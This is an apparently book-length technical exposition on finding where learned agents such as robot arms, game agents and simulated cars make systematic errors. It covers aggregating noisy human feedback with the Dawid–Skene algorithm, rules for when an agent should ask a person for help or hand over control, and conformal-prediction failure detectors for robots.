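Even people who watch closely leave some errors uncorrected. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a real robot arm placing coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for half of the participants and in only 25 per cent for the other half. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, so they had good reason to pay attention.

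People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its errors, and interfere needlessly with the incompetent one. Tiredness may be part of the reason, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections by hand and the competent one only 16. The resulting labels would make a bad policy look better than it is and a good policy look worse.

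These results seem to conflict with the assumption, made by Zhu and colleagues in their experiments, that supervisors become less attentive as a policy improves. But the competent robot in the study by Wang and colleagues still failed one time in four, which is often enough to keep anyone alert. Their study did not test what happens when a supervisor watches for hours and the policy almost never fails, as a safety driver waiting for the first ambulance would have to.

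## How contradictory verdicts become a map of likely errors

After people give their verdicts, the agent has a list of labels for each observation it has encountered. One list might contain ten zeros and another nine zeros and a one, where 0 means "acceptable" and 1 means "unacceptable". The agent must turn each list into a probability that the observation is a blind spot, and must also estimate this probability for observations without a list.

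### Why counting votes fails

Settling a mixed list of verdicts by majority vote labels almost every situation safe, because errors are nearly always the minority. MIT CSAIL describes a car that acts correctly nine times out of ten in a situation that sometimes includes an ambulance, and a majority vote would label that situation safe.

Collecting more labels makes a majority vote less likely to find a blind spot. Suppose the policy's action is wrong in 10 per cent of the encounters behind a blind spot. With one label, the vote finds the blind spot 10 per cent of the time. With three labels it does so 2.8 per cent of the time, and with eleven, 0.03 per cent. More labels make the vote more reliable at showing that the action is usually acceptable, but a blind spot can exist even when that is true.

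The opposite rule flags every observation with at least one "unacceptable" label. This works for direct verdicts from a reliable judge, but not for raw demonstrations, where the agent labels harmless differences from the person as unacceptable. If harmless differences occur 10 per cent of the time and each observation has ten labels, the rule will wrongly flag 65 per cent of safe observations.

A better rule would account for how often "unacceptable" turns up at safe observations and how often at blind spots. Those rates would be easy to calculate if someone had already sorted the observations into these two groups, but sorting them requires the rates.

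### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Medical researchers had a similar problem when several doctors took the same patient's history and recorded different answers, with no way to find out which was true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. Their algorithm makes initial estimates of the true answers, uses them to estimate the error rates, uses the error rates to improve the estimated answers, and repeats. This is an example of expectation maximisation (EM), a general method for problems with hidden quantities.

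The most probable label can differ from the one most labellers chose. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with three labellers and two categories, A and B, where only 20 per cent of items belong to A. Two labellers choose A for an item, but they also choose A for 40 and 30 per cent of the items that belong to B. The third chooses B, and does so for only 10 per cent of the items that belong to A. The probability that the item belongs to A is 0.11.

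Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a single table of rates for all labels when they apply the algorithm to blind spots, because one judge provides every label. Although at least one of two doctors who record different answers must be wrong, contradictory direct verdicts on an observation may all be right, because they describe different real states that look the same to the agent.

Let $n_{im}$ be the number of times that observation $i$ received label $m$, and let $L_{ij}$ be the current probability that observation $i$ belongs to class $j$, where class 0 is "safe" and class 1 is "blind spot". The algorithm starts with the share of each label, so an observation with three "unacceptable" labels in ten starts with a 0.3 probability of being a blind spot. It then alternates between two steps. The M-step estimates the rates from the current probabilities of all $N$ observations:

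$$\rho_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L_{ij}, \qquad \psi_{jm} = \frac{\sum_i L_{ij}\, n_{im}}{\sum_{m'}\sum_i L_{ij}\, n_{im'}}$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the prior, the estimated share of all observations that belong to class $j$. The four numbers $\psi_{jm}$ form the confusion matrix, which gives the probability that an observation of class $j$ receives label $m$. The E-step then uses Bayes' theorem to recalculate the probability for each observation:

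$$L_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_m \psi_{jm}^{\,n_{im}}}{\sum_{q} \rho_q \prod_m \psi_{qm}^{\,n_{im}}}$$

The algorithm stops when the values no longer change. The E-step multiplies the probabilities of the labels, which is correct only if the labels are independent once the class is known. Labels from successive steps of one run are not independent in this way, so the algorithm tends to be too confident about them.

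To illustrate these steps, suppose ten observations have ten labels each. Eight of the observations have one "unacceptable" label each, and the other two have five.

| Round | Prior of blind spots | "Unacceptable" rate, safe | "Unacceptable" rate, blind spot | Probability with five | Probability with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
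| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| End | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A majority vote would have tied on the two observations with five "unacceptable" labels. The algorithm separates them from the rest without any outside information about which observations are blind spots. But it only finds two groups whose labels follow different patterns. It treats the group with more "unacceptable" labels as the blind spots because of its starting values, and this grouping may not match the real division between safe and unsafe.

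Dawid and Skene called their method "slow but sure". *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) sped it up by up to eight times, with similar accuracy, by rounding each probability to 0 or 1 after every E-step.

### Direct verdicts and mismatches

For direct verdicts, such as corrections, Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix the safe row of the confusion matrix at 100 per cent "acceptable" and 0 per cent "unacceptable". They do this because the agent's action at a safe observation is acceptable in every real state that looks that way, so a reliable judge never objects. The algorithm then estimates only the prior and the row for blind spots.

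Suppose 10 per cent of observations are blind spots, and a blind spot draws an "unacceptable" label 10 per cent of the time. After ten "acceptable" labels, the probability that an observation is a blind spot is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.1 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.9 \times 1^{10}} \approx 0.037$$

so ten good verdicts lower it from 0.10 to about 0.037. It takes 23 to bring it below 0.01. A single "unacceptable" label raises it to 1, because the constraint makes such a label impossible at a safe observation.

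That certainty holds only if the judge never objects by mistake. If the judge wrongly objects to one acceptable action in 100, a list with one objection in ten gives a probability of only 0.32. With real people, it would be safer to replace the zero with a small number. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly add a fraction of a count to every cell of their tables to stabilise the estimates.

With mismatches from raw demonstrations, both classes can receive both labels, so the algorithm has to estimate both rows. Suppose again that 10 per cent of observations are blind spots, and that the person's action differs from the agent's 10 per cent of the time at safe observations and 40 per cent of the time at blind spots. Three mismatches in ten then give

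$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4^3 \times 0.6^7}{0.1 \times 0.4^3 \times 0.6^7 + 0.9 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^7} \approx 0.29$$

and four give about 0.71. Replacing one match with a mismatch multiplies the odds by six, so the verdict changes between three and four mismatches, whereas a majority vote would need six.

Both calculations assume that all blind spots share the same rate of "unacceptable" labels, which can make the algorithm underestimate the risk of the rarest errors. If an observation hides an ambulance only once in 200 encounters, ten good verdicts should lower the probability that it is a blind spot only from 0.10 to 0.096. An algorithm that has learned an average rate of 10 per cent from other blind spots will lower it to 0.037.

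### From labelled observations to a map

The algorithm returns a label and a confidence for each observation that someone has judged. To label the rest, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each split the observations by a series of simple tests, such as whether the fruit is to the right of column 5. They train each tree on a different random sample of the data and combine the trees' predictions. Observations with more confident labels count for more in training.

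Blind spots are usually rare, and this class imbalance is a problem for any classifier. If 2 per cent of observations are blind spots, a forest that labels everything safe is right 98 per cent of the time but finds no blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore oversample the blind spots, repeating them in the training data until they are as numerous as the safe observations. They choose the forest's settings by F1 score.

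Oversampling blind spots inflates the forest's probability estimates. If 10 per cent of observations are blind spots and the training data contain nine copies of each, the estimated odds of a blind spot are nine times too high. An observation with a true probability of 0.10 then gets a score of about 0.50, and one with 0.25 gets about 0.75. If the agent treated every score above 0.50 as a warning, it would ask for help far too often.

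To correct this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues hold 30 per cent of the data out of training and do not oversample it. They run the forest on this held-out data and set the threshold so that the share it flags equals the prior estimated by the Dawid–Skene algorithm. With 1,000 held-out observations and an estimated prior of 10 per cent, the threshold is the score that 100 of them reach.

This procedure corrects the number of warnings, but it does not make each score an accurate probability. Any error in the prior also directly affects the agent's behaviour, since a prior that is half the true value produces half as many warnings as it should. A designer who knows how harmful errors are and how burdensome questions are can instead set the threshold by weighing the two.

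### Comparison with simpler methods

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the algorithm with two simpler methods in Catcher. One used a majority vote, and the other gave the forest all the labels without combining them. They ran the experiment 25 times, using only feedback with mismatch noise, and weighted the F1 scores by how often the agent's policy visits each observation.

With randomly chosen states, Dawid–Skene did much better than majority vote or the raw labels, whether the judge was strict or lenient. Majority vote labelled most observations safe, and the raw labels gave a poor estimate of how common blind spots were. With demonstrations, all three methods did worse, but Dawid–Skene kept its advantage when the judge was strict.

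With demonstrations and a lenient judge, Dawid–Skene only tied with majority vote, although it was still much better than using the raw labels. Many safe observations had "unacceptable" labels because of harmless mismatches, and the algorithm could not fully correct these labels. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) explains that, in general, Dawid–Skene is better when its assumptions about the labels hold, but majority vote assumes less and can do better when they fail. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm gives most of the weight on every item to labellers who are expert in only one type, and it gets the other type wrong.

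The comparison provides little evidence about corrections from a reliable judge, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not include among their baselines a rule that flags every observation with an objection. With a reliable judge, that rule would identify the same certain blind spots as the constrained algorithm. The algorithm would add an estimate of how doubtful the remaining observations are and a prior for setting the threshold.

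Outside robotics, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated people who checked whether a product belonged in a category. Here too, Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels markedly better than majority vote, whereas weighting each vote by a running score of the person's reliability barely helped. The better labels also produced a better classifier.

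In Catcher, the forest itself usually added only modest error. With random states, mismatch labels and a strict judge, the F1 score was 0.997 on observations with feedback and 0.993 on those without. With corrections from a lenient judge, it was 0.636 on observations with feedback and 0.520 on those without. Generalising is easy in Catcher, so these figures are probably close to the best case.

### Better labels but worse play

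The demonstrators in those experiments always chose the best action. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced them with a demonstrator who picked at random among all acceptable actions. With 50,000 labels in Catcher, this raised the share of observations that Dawid–Skene labelled correctly from 0.477, which is worse than chance, to 0.929. The improvement came even though random choice creates more mismatches, which one would expect to make blind spots harder to find.

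Perfect demonstrations split the safe observations into two groups. On the left of the screen, where all fruit is good, the agent and the demonstrator always made the same move, so there were no mismatches. On the right, some safe observations still had mismatches, because the agent's moves there were acceptable but not the best. The algorithm sorts observations into two groups, and it separated those that never had a mismatch from all the others. It therefore classified many safe observations on the right as blind spots.

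On the left too, a demonstrator who acts at random within the acceptable range sometimes differs from the agent. All safe observations then have some mismatches, blind spots have many more, and the algorithm separates the two correctly. It needs many labels, and with few, the imperfect demonstrator gave worse results than the perfect one.

The agent then played with the resulting model and asked for the right action wherever the model predicted a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an agent that had trained too briefly in the simulator to learn the best policy:

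| Demonstrator | Simulator policy | Labelling accuracy | F1, unseen observations | Reward | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best actions | optimal | 0.477 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| acceptable actions | optimal | 0.929 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| best actions | suboptimal | 0.388 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| acceptable actions | suboptimal | 0.944 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

With the optimal simulator policy, the change of demonstrator nearly doubled the labelling accuracy but reduced the reward from 44.9 to −9.7. The reward fell because, with the imperfect demonstrator, the algorithm's prior underestimated how common blind spots were, so the threshold was too high and the agent asked too rarely. More labels made the agent play worse, because they increased the algorithm's confidence in its labels while the prior stayed too low.

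Suppose 200 of 1,000 observations are blind spots and a model gives all 200 the highest scores. If the estimated prior is 5 per cent, the agent asks at only 50 of them and makes its usual mistake at the other 150. With a much worse model and an estimated prior of 60 per cent, the agent would ask at 600 observations and probably catch more than half of the blind spots, but several hundred of its questions would be needless. The perfect demonstrations in Catcher similarly made the agent cautious for the wrong reason.

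The ranking was far better with the imperfect demonstrator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured it with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen blind spot scores higher than a randomly chosen safe observation. The AUC was 0.96 with the imperfect demonstrator and 0.60 with the perfect one; guessing would give 0.50. When they gave both models the true prior, the agent with the imperfect demonstrator earned much more reward than the agent with the perfect one.

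Nobody knows the true prior outside an experiment, so the researchers tried mixing the two kinds of data. They used perfect demonstrations for 33 per cent of the labels and estimated the prior from these alone. They used imperfect demonstrations for the rest, to decide which observations were blind spots. The agent did much better than with imperfect demonstrations alone. But this replaces a prior that is too low with one that errs towards caution, and the errors might fall differently in another task.

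The suboptimal simulator policy also made the agent cautious when the demonstrator was perfect. At many safe observations, the agent's action was never the best one, so it never matched the demonstrator's and the algorithm flagged those observations. The agent asked for help at half of all steps and earned the highest reward in the table. Part of that reward was unrelated to the model, because an agent that plays badly spends less time directly under bad fruit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that performance is equal to the original or better when both the policy and the demonstrator are imperfect. This is true of the labels and the F1 scores, but the reward was 17.7, compared with 44.9 originally.

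### Separating blind spots from carelessness

Even a perfect map shows only where an agent goes wrong, not which feature it is missing. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how an observer who knows the full state and the best policy can infer from an actor's mistakes which features the actor cannot perceive. The actor may be a program or a person.

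In the model, the actor guesses the missing features, then takes the best action for that imagined state, except for a certain share of random slips. The observer calculates which combination of missing features and slips best explains the recorded actions. This is useful because missing features call for a better sensor or display, while slips call for more practice or fewer distractions.

In one test, a program had to collect green objects and avoid red ones without being able to tell the colours apart. From 100 recorded actions, the model gave a 70 per cent probability to the correct answer, that colour was the only feature missing. It overestimated the rate of slips, putting it at 40 per cent when the true rate was 10. Allowing for slips still helped, because when the program acted at random 30 per cent of the time, a version of the model that assumed almost no slips mistook the random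 actions for further blind spots. The method also identified a blind spot in people who cooked from memory in a kitchen task where salt and sugar looked the same. But it needs an observer who already knows every relevant feature, and such an observer is rarely available when a car meets something its designers did not think of.

### Camera images and neural networks

All of this requires each observation to come up many times. Catcher has few enough positions for each to collect a list of labels, but a car's camera never records exactly the same image twice. If every list contains one label, the data show only the overall share of "unacceptable" labels. That one number is not enough for the algorithm to work out three unknowns, the prior and the rate of "unacceptable" labels in each of the two classes.

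Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest first grouping similar images, or converting them into a few features that describe the task and ignore its appearance, so that the algorithm could combine the labels within each group. They would also replace the forest with a neural network and create varied new examples of blind spots instead of repeating the few they have. They have not tested these ideas. Large groups mix dangerous situations with harmless ones, which creates more aliasing, but small groups contain too few labels.

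In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) predicted a driving network's errors directly from images. They trained the network to steer and choose a speed using a third of about 150,000 short recordings of people driving in Switzerland. A second network learned to predict whether the first would differ from the human driver by more than a set tolerance within the next two seconds. They trained the two networks on separate recordings because a network's errors on its own training data are too small to show how it will perform on new data.

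They did not combine labels, so every mismatch counted as a failure. This showed at junctions, where the driving network did badly partly because it had no information about where the driver wanted to go. A wider tolerance removed some of this noise. In the results, "safer" means fewer large mismatches, not fewer accidents. When people drove 10 per cent of the time, choosing those moments by predicted failure was safer than choosing them at regular intervals, by 7 per cent with a tolerance of 5 degrees and 2 km/h and by 53 per cent with 10 degrees and 5 km/h. The failure predictor also did better than a standard estimate of the driving network's uncertainty.

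For robot arms, *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on the internal features of general-purpose robot policies instead of raw images. These features differ between successful and failed attempts. The paper leaves open whether a detector trained in simulation would work on a real robot. Labelling takes little effort because someone only has to record whether each attempt succeeded, but every step of a failed attempt is then labelled bad. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and drops it beside the bowl, the good grasp gets the same label as the drop.

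*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with this noise during training. Its detector scores each step, and training pushes the highest score in a failed attempt above the highest score in a successful one. Within a failed attempt, training also pushes the average score after the sharpest rise above the average before it. Nobody has to mark the step where the attempt went wrong. Compared with labelling every step of a failed attempt as bad, this method raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on failed and successful attempts, by 19.4 points for one policy and 18.6 for another.

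They also set the threshold without estimating how common failures are. They run the detector on successful attempts it has not seen and set the threshold so that the detector would raise false alarms in at most a chosen share of them, between 15 and 25 per cent in the main tests. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that limit for new successful attempts if they resemble the old ones. It avoids the faulty prior that spoiled the Catcher results, but it does not guarantee a limit on how many failures the detector will miss.

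On a real robot arm, the detector reached balanced accuracies of 0.91 and 0.97 on two sets of tasks it had not been trained on. However, the policy failed in almost 40 per cent of attempts, so the detector had far more failures to learn from than it would with a policy that fails once in 200 attempts.

Aliasing limits these detectors too. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the actions a policy produces. If a robot cannot tell a glass jar from a plastic one, it starts the same movement towards both, so such a detector has no difference to detect until the consequences change the robot's next actions.

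## When to ask for help and who should act

At every step, an agent with a blind-spot model uses it to predict the probability that the current observation is a blind spot. If the probability is below a threshold, the agent takes the action its policy prescribes. If it is above, the agent asks a person for the right action, takes it, and returns to its own policy at the next step.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this in the altered Flappy Bird, with a program answering the questions. They compared agents that used a blind-spot model with one that never asked and one that asked at every step. These are the results with a lenient judge:

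| Agent | Reward | Share of steps with a question | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% | 0% |
| Model from reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% | −17% |
| Model from raw demonstrations | −186 | 23% | 39% |
| Model from corrections | −125 | 14% | 58% |
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 100% |

Asking at every step earned 329 points more than never asking. The model built from corrections gained 191 of those points (58 per cent) with about one seventh of the questions. But its reward was still −125, so the bird must have kept incurring the 100-point penalty for flying high near copper pipes.

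The agent earned less reward with the model learned from reviewed demonstrations than with no model. As in Catcher, the review had approved the agent's actions on the way to danger, so the agent flew high near the copper pipes without asking for help. This explains why the model helped so little, but not why the reward was lower, because an agent that never asks makes the same mistake. Perhaps the few answers the agent did receive left the bird in positions that the agent's own policy handled badly. The difference could also be due to chance, since the published figures have no error margins. With a strict judge, who leaves little for a review to approve, reviewed demonstrations raised the reward from −319 to −151.

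### What a question is worth

The blind-spot models in this experiment gave equal weight to missed errors and needless questions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest weighing the two by their costs instead. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's next action is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_q$ the cost of a question. If the person always answers correctly, the agent should ask when

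$$p\,C_e > C_q$$

If the penalty is 100 for an error and 2 for a question, the threshold for asking is $p = 0.02$. If the person answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer carries the same penalty as the agent's own error, the expected penalty for asking is $2 + 0.01 \times 100 = 3$, which raises the threshold to 0.03.

In this rule, $p$ is the probability that the agent's action is unacceptable, which can be much lower than the probability that the observation is a blind spot. If one large white vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, $p$ is only 0.005, even when the car is certain that it has a blind spot. If an error carries a loss of 100, the expected loss from driving on is 0.5, which is less than the loss of 2 from asking, so the car should not ask. If an error carries a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 5 and the car should ask. To estimate $p$, the agent can multiply the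 probability of a blind spot by the share of encounters at blind spots in which its action is unacceptable.

The rule also leaves out any cautious action the agent could take by itself. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the vehicle ahead is an ambulance, and the penalty is 100 for driving past an ambulance and 5 for pulling over for an ordinary car. Driving on has an expected penalty of 10, so under the rule, the agent should ask even if the penalty for asking is 6. But pulling over without asking has an expected penalty of only 4.5.

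*Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) describes a more general calculation. The system predicts how the person is likely to answer and what it would do after each answer. It requests the person's answer only if the expected result is better than deciding alone, after accounting for the burden of asking. The method also trains the system's predictions together with its rule for asking, so that training focuses on the cases people find hard. In classifying galaxies and detecting the spread of breast cancer, the resulting teams of people and machines did better than either did alone. Joint training helped most when the model was too limited to learn the whole task well and when some errors were more serious than others.

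Even a perfect estimate of $p$ can be a poor guide to handing over control, because the helper may be unable to rescue the situation. What matters is the difference between two expected outcomes,

$$\tau(s) = Q_{\text{help}}(s) - Q_{\text{continue}}(s)$$

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for small language models doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each decision the agent could continue, hand over to a helper or give up. The team reset the simulation to the same point to run each option, which is impossible on a road. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best in 46 per cent of cases and giving up in 48 per cent. Recalibrating the predictions could not separate these cases, because it changes the predicted risks without changing their order.

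The team then trained a controller on the results of each option and tested it on 300 new tasks, which it could hand over to a stronger model, GPT-5.4. It handed over 35 per cent of the tasks, and its overall success rate was 45 per cent. A controller that handed over tasks when it predicted failure handed over 48 per cent, but its overall success rate was only 37 per cent. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40 per cent, so more help was not always better. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better hand-offs and how much from better decisions to give up. The advantage was small in offline tests on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help was for the model to check its own answer.

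### People with blind spots of their own

Many helpers are reliable only in some situations, so an average error rate is too crude. In their 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate where the person and the agent are each likely to fail. They use the agent's record of its practice in a simulator that has trucks but no ambulances, and a set of demonstrations from roads that have ambulances but no trucks.

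The system first looks for features that the person uses and the agent ignores. It fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the person's actions from everything the agent can perceive, then drops the features with zero weight. For example, tree colour should get no weight if the person drives the same way past green and red trees. The fitted model is also a rough copy of the person's policy.

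Some of the remaining features duplicate information the agent already has. A car that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a proximity sensor gains little from a camera feature that detects the same vehicle. The system therefore removes candidate features one at a time, retrains the model, and leaves out any feature whose removal doesn't make the predictions less accurate. This can discard features that are useful only in combination, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that enough useful features remained for the method to work well.

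Next, the system labels blind spots. It labels every simulated state as safe for the agent, on the assumption that the agent acts perfectly in the simulator. The copy of the person's policy predicts what the person would do in each state, and the system records a blind spot for the person wherever the predicted action has a much lower Q-value than the agent's.

The demonstrations come without Q-values, so the system has to compare the person's actions with the agent's. If the two would do the same thing, either can act. If they differ and one of the missing features is present, such as a nearby ambulance, the system records a blind spot for the agent. If they differ and none of these features is present, it treats the difference as the person's mistake.

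This last rule could be dangerous for a car that cannot perceive ambulances. When the person pulls over for one, the car detects no missing feature, so the system would record a human error and learn to rely on the car more. The method is therefore better suited to a car that has learned to ignore ambulances than to one that lacks the sensor to detect them.

### Estimating how common each blind spot is

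A simulator can produce almost unlimited data, but demonstrations are scarce, so training on all the labels unadjusted would make human blind spots look far more common than they are. The system therefore estimates the shares of real-world situations where only the person has a blind spot ($\alpha_h$), only the agent has one ($\alpha_a$), or neither does ($\alpha_n$).

The simulator is assumed to contain only states that are safe for both and states where the person has a blind spot. The demonstrations are assumed to contain only states that are safe for both and states where the agent has one. If $r_h$ is the rate of human blind spots in the simulator data and $r_a$ the rate of agent blind spots in the demonstrations, then

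$$r_h = \frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h + \alpha_n}, \qquad r_a = \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a + \alpha_n}, \qquad \alpha_h + \alpha_a + \alpha_n = 1$$

Suppose $r_h$ is 0.2 and $r_a$ is 0.1. The first equation gives $\alpha_h = 0.25\,\alpha_n$ and the second gives $\alpha_a \approx 0.111\,\alpha_n$. The three shares add up to 1, so $1.361\,\alpha_n = 1$. The person has a blind spot in about 18 per cent of the real world, the agent in 8 per cent, and neither in 73 per cent (these add up to 99 because of rounding).

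The calculation depends on each data set having realistic proportions. If the simulator's designers included so many trucks that $r_h$ was 0.4, the person's estimated share would rise to 38 per cent and the agent's would fall to 6 per cent, even though nothing on the real road had changed.

The system resamples its labelled data to match these shares and trains two random forests. One estimates the probability $p_a$ that a state is a blind spot for the agent, and the other estimates the probability $p_h$ that it is a blind spot for the person.

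### Handing over control

At each step, the agent acts if $p_a \le p_h$, and otherwise the person does. This treats changing control as free. If the two probabilities were the chances of an error at this step, the earlier cost rule would transfer control to the person only when

$$(p_a - p_h)\,C_e > C_q$$

If the costs are 100 and 2 and the person errs 1 per cent of the time, the agent's threshold is again 0.03. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention that other rules could minimise the number of hand-offs, but test only the simple comparison. A real driver, even an alert one, could not take and return the wheel at every step.

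They tested the method in a new version of Catcher and on the simulated highway, again using a program to simulate the person. The Catcher agent had practised with red and blue fruit of a single size and had learned to ignore size. The simulated person knew only blue fruit, both large and small. In the full game, the agent made systematic errors with large blue fruit, and the person made them with small red fruit. On the highway, the agent had blind spots near ambulances, and the person had them near trucks.

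In both games, the agent and person together earned much more than either alone. They earned nearly as much as a benchmark controller that learned when to hand over control by practising in the full game with the true rewards, which would not be available on a road. The team also left the agent in control more often than the benchmark did. In the highway game, rewards fell as ambulances became more common, because sometimes neither the agent nor the person had a safe move.

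The search for missing features was essential. Trees were green in the highway simulator but red in the demonstrations and the full game. When the researchers skipped the search and used every feature, the system associated red trees with the agent's blind spots. Since red trees were everywhere, it always gave control to the person, so it did no better than the person alone.

The researchers also made the simulated person act at random some of the time. This lowered the method's reward, but by less than it lowered the alternatives' rewards. The method beat the benchmark controller, which had trained with a person who made no random errors. The method chose the agent over the person wherever both could act, because it had counted unexplained differences as human mistakes.

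The method excludes states in which the agent and the human both have a blind spot, and none of the three shares covers them. In the highway example, such a state could arise when an ambulance approaches among trucks. If $p_a$ is 0.90 and $p_h$ is 0.95, the comparison leaves the agent in control, although both are likely to fail. When both probabilities are high, a third option such as slowing down would help if it is safe.

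### Detecting failures while a robot works

A map of blind spots estimates risk before the agent acts. A runtime failure detector monitors the agent as it acts and raises an alarm when the attempt seems to be going wrong. Many recent detectors for robot arms use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that limits false alarms.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the alarm threshold for each task at the highest risk score that the detector gave across 19 successful attempts. If another successful attempt is statistically like the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent.

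A guarantee of at most 5 per cent false alarms needs at least 19 attempts, and a 1 per cent guarantee needs at least 99. The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 attempts the researchers might have recorded. For any one set, there is a 14 per cent chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10 per cent ($0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$). A detector that gave random scores would satisfy the guarantee while catching only about 5 per cent of failures.

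*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons why such a guarantee may fail on real robots. Successive measurements depend on one another, sensors drift, hardware wears out, and surroundings and operators change. The paper concludes that its guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment.

*Foresight* (2026) has the same limitation. Its detector uses a world model's predictions of the results of the robot's actions, so it needs no access to the policy's internals. It learns from attempts labelled only as successes or failures. It works particularly well on long tasks, but running a large world model takes time, so it may be too slow for robots that must react quickly.

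One response is to include changed conditions in the data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier *SAFE* detector, which uses a robot policy's internal features. They reran the policy with distracting objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions, then used these new attempts to train the detector and set its threshold. On a real robot arm, the detector's average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another.

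These are clear improvements over *SAFE*, but more than half of the test attempts failed, so a detector that raised the alarm every time would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. For the first policy, this constant alarm beats both detectors by this measure, although it would be useless in practice. The team also notes that the added data do not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change arbitrarily.

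Some robot policies generate their actions as a series of tokens, as a language model generates text, with a probability for each possible token. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a second network to decide when the robot should ask for help, based on the uncertainty in these probabilities and how it changes over time. Training this network on detailed labels gave the most reliable results, but coarser labels were a practical substitute. The paper found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline. Like other uncertainty estimates, this signal gives no warning when the policy is certain but wrong.

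### Robots that ask

An alarm signals that something may be wrong, but not what kind of help the robot needs. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes an unclear instruction from a task that its robot arm cannot do. Before each stage of a task, the robot's policy proposes ten sequences of actions. A learned world model predicts the outcome of each, and a model that handles images and text describes the outcomes in words. Another such model then estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

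Conformal prediction turns these estimates into a set of plausible options. If the set contains a single action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, such as which of two bins the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and guide the arm.

The set is guaranteed to include every correct option at least 85 per cent of the time. To make this hold at every stage of a task, the team based the threshold on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option in each example task. The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the 80 starting scenes and instructions used to set the threshold. It also assumes that the descriptions match what the actions will do. If the world model predicts that a cup will land in the bin and it falls on the floor, the guarantee does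 not apply.

The 85 per cent success rate is an average over all cases, whether or not the robot asks for help. If the robot acts without asking in half of them, the errors permitted in 15 per cent of all cases could all fall in that half, and the robot would then be wrong 30 per cent of the time when it acts alone.

The system needed less physical help than two alternatives. When the task was to put a cup in a bin, people controlled the robot for 6 per cent of the steps, compared with 10 per cent when they watched and decided for themselves when to step in, and 16 per cent when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. For inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single step, which favours their system. But the figures leave out the effort of watching the robot throughout, which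 was required only when people decided for themselves when to step in.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a robot's requests for help with 20 people. The robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, explored an outdoor area and sometimes got stuck or went over the same ground again. A supervisor could help by placing a waypoint on a map. The robot's policy for alerting the supervisor had learned from 134 recorded missions in a simulator. During training, its network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help. The trained policy sent most of its alerts when the robot was unlikely to progress alone, especially if help was likely to make a difference.

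Each person supervised three ten-minute missions while also checking pictures of objects that the robot had detected:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
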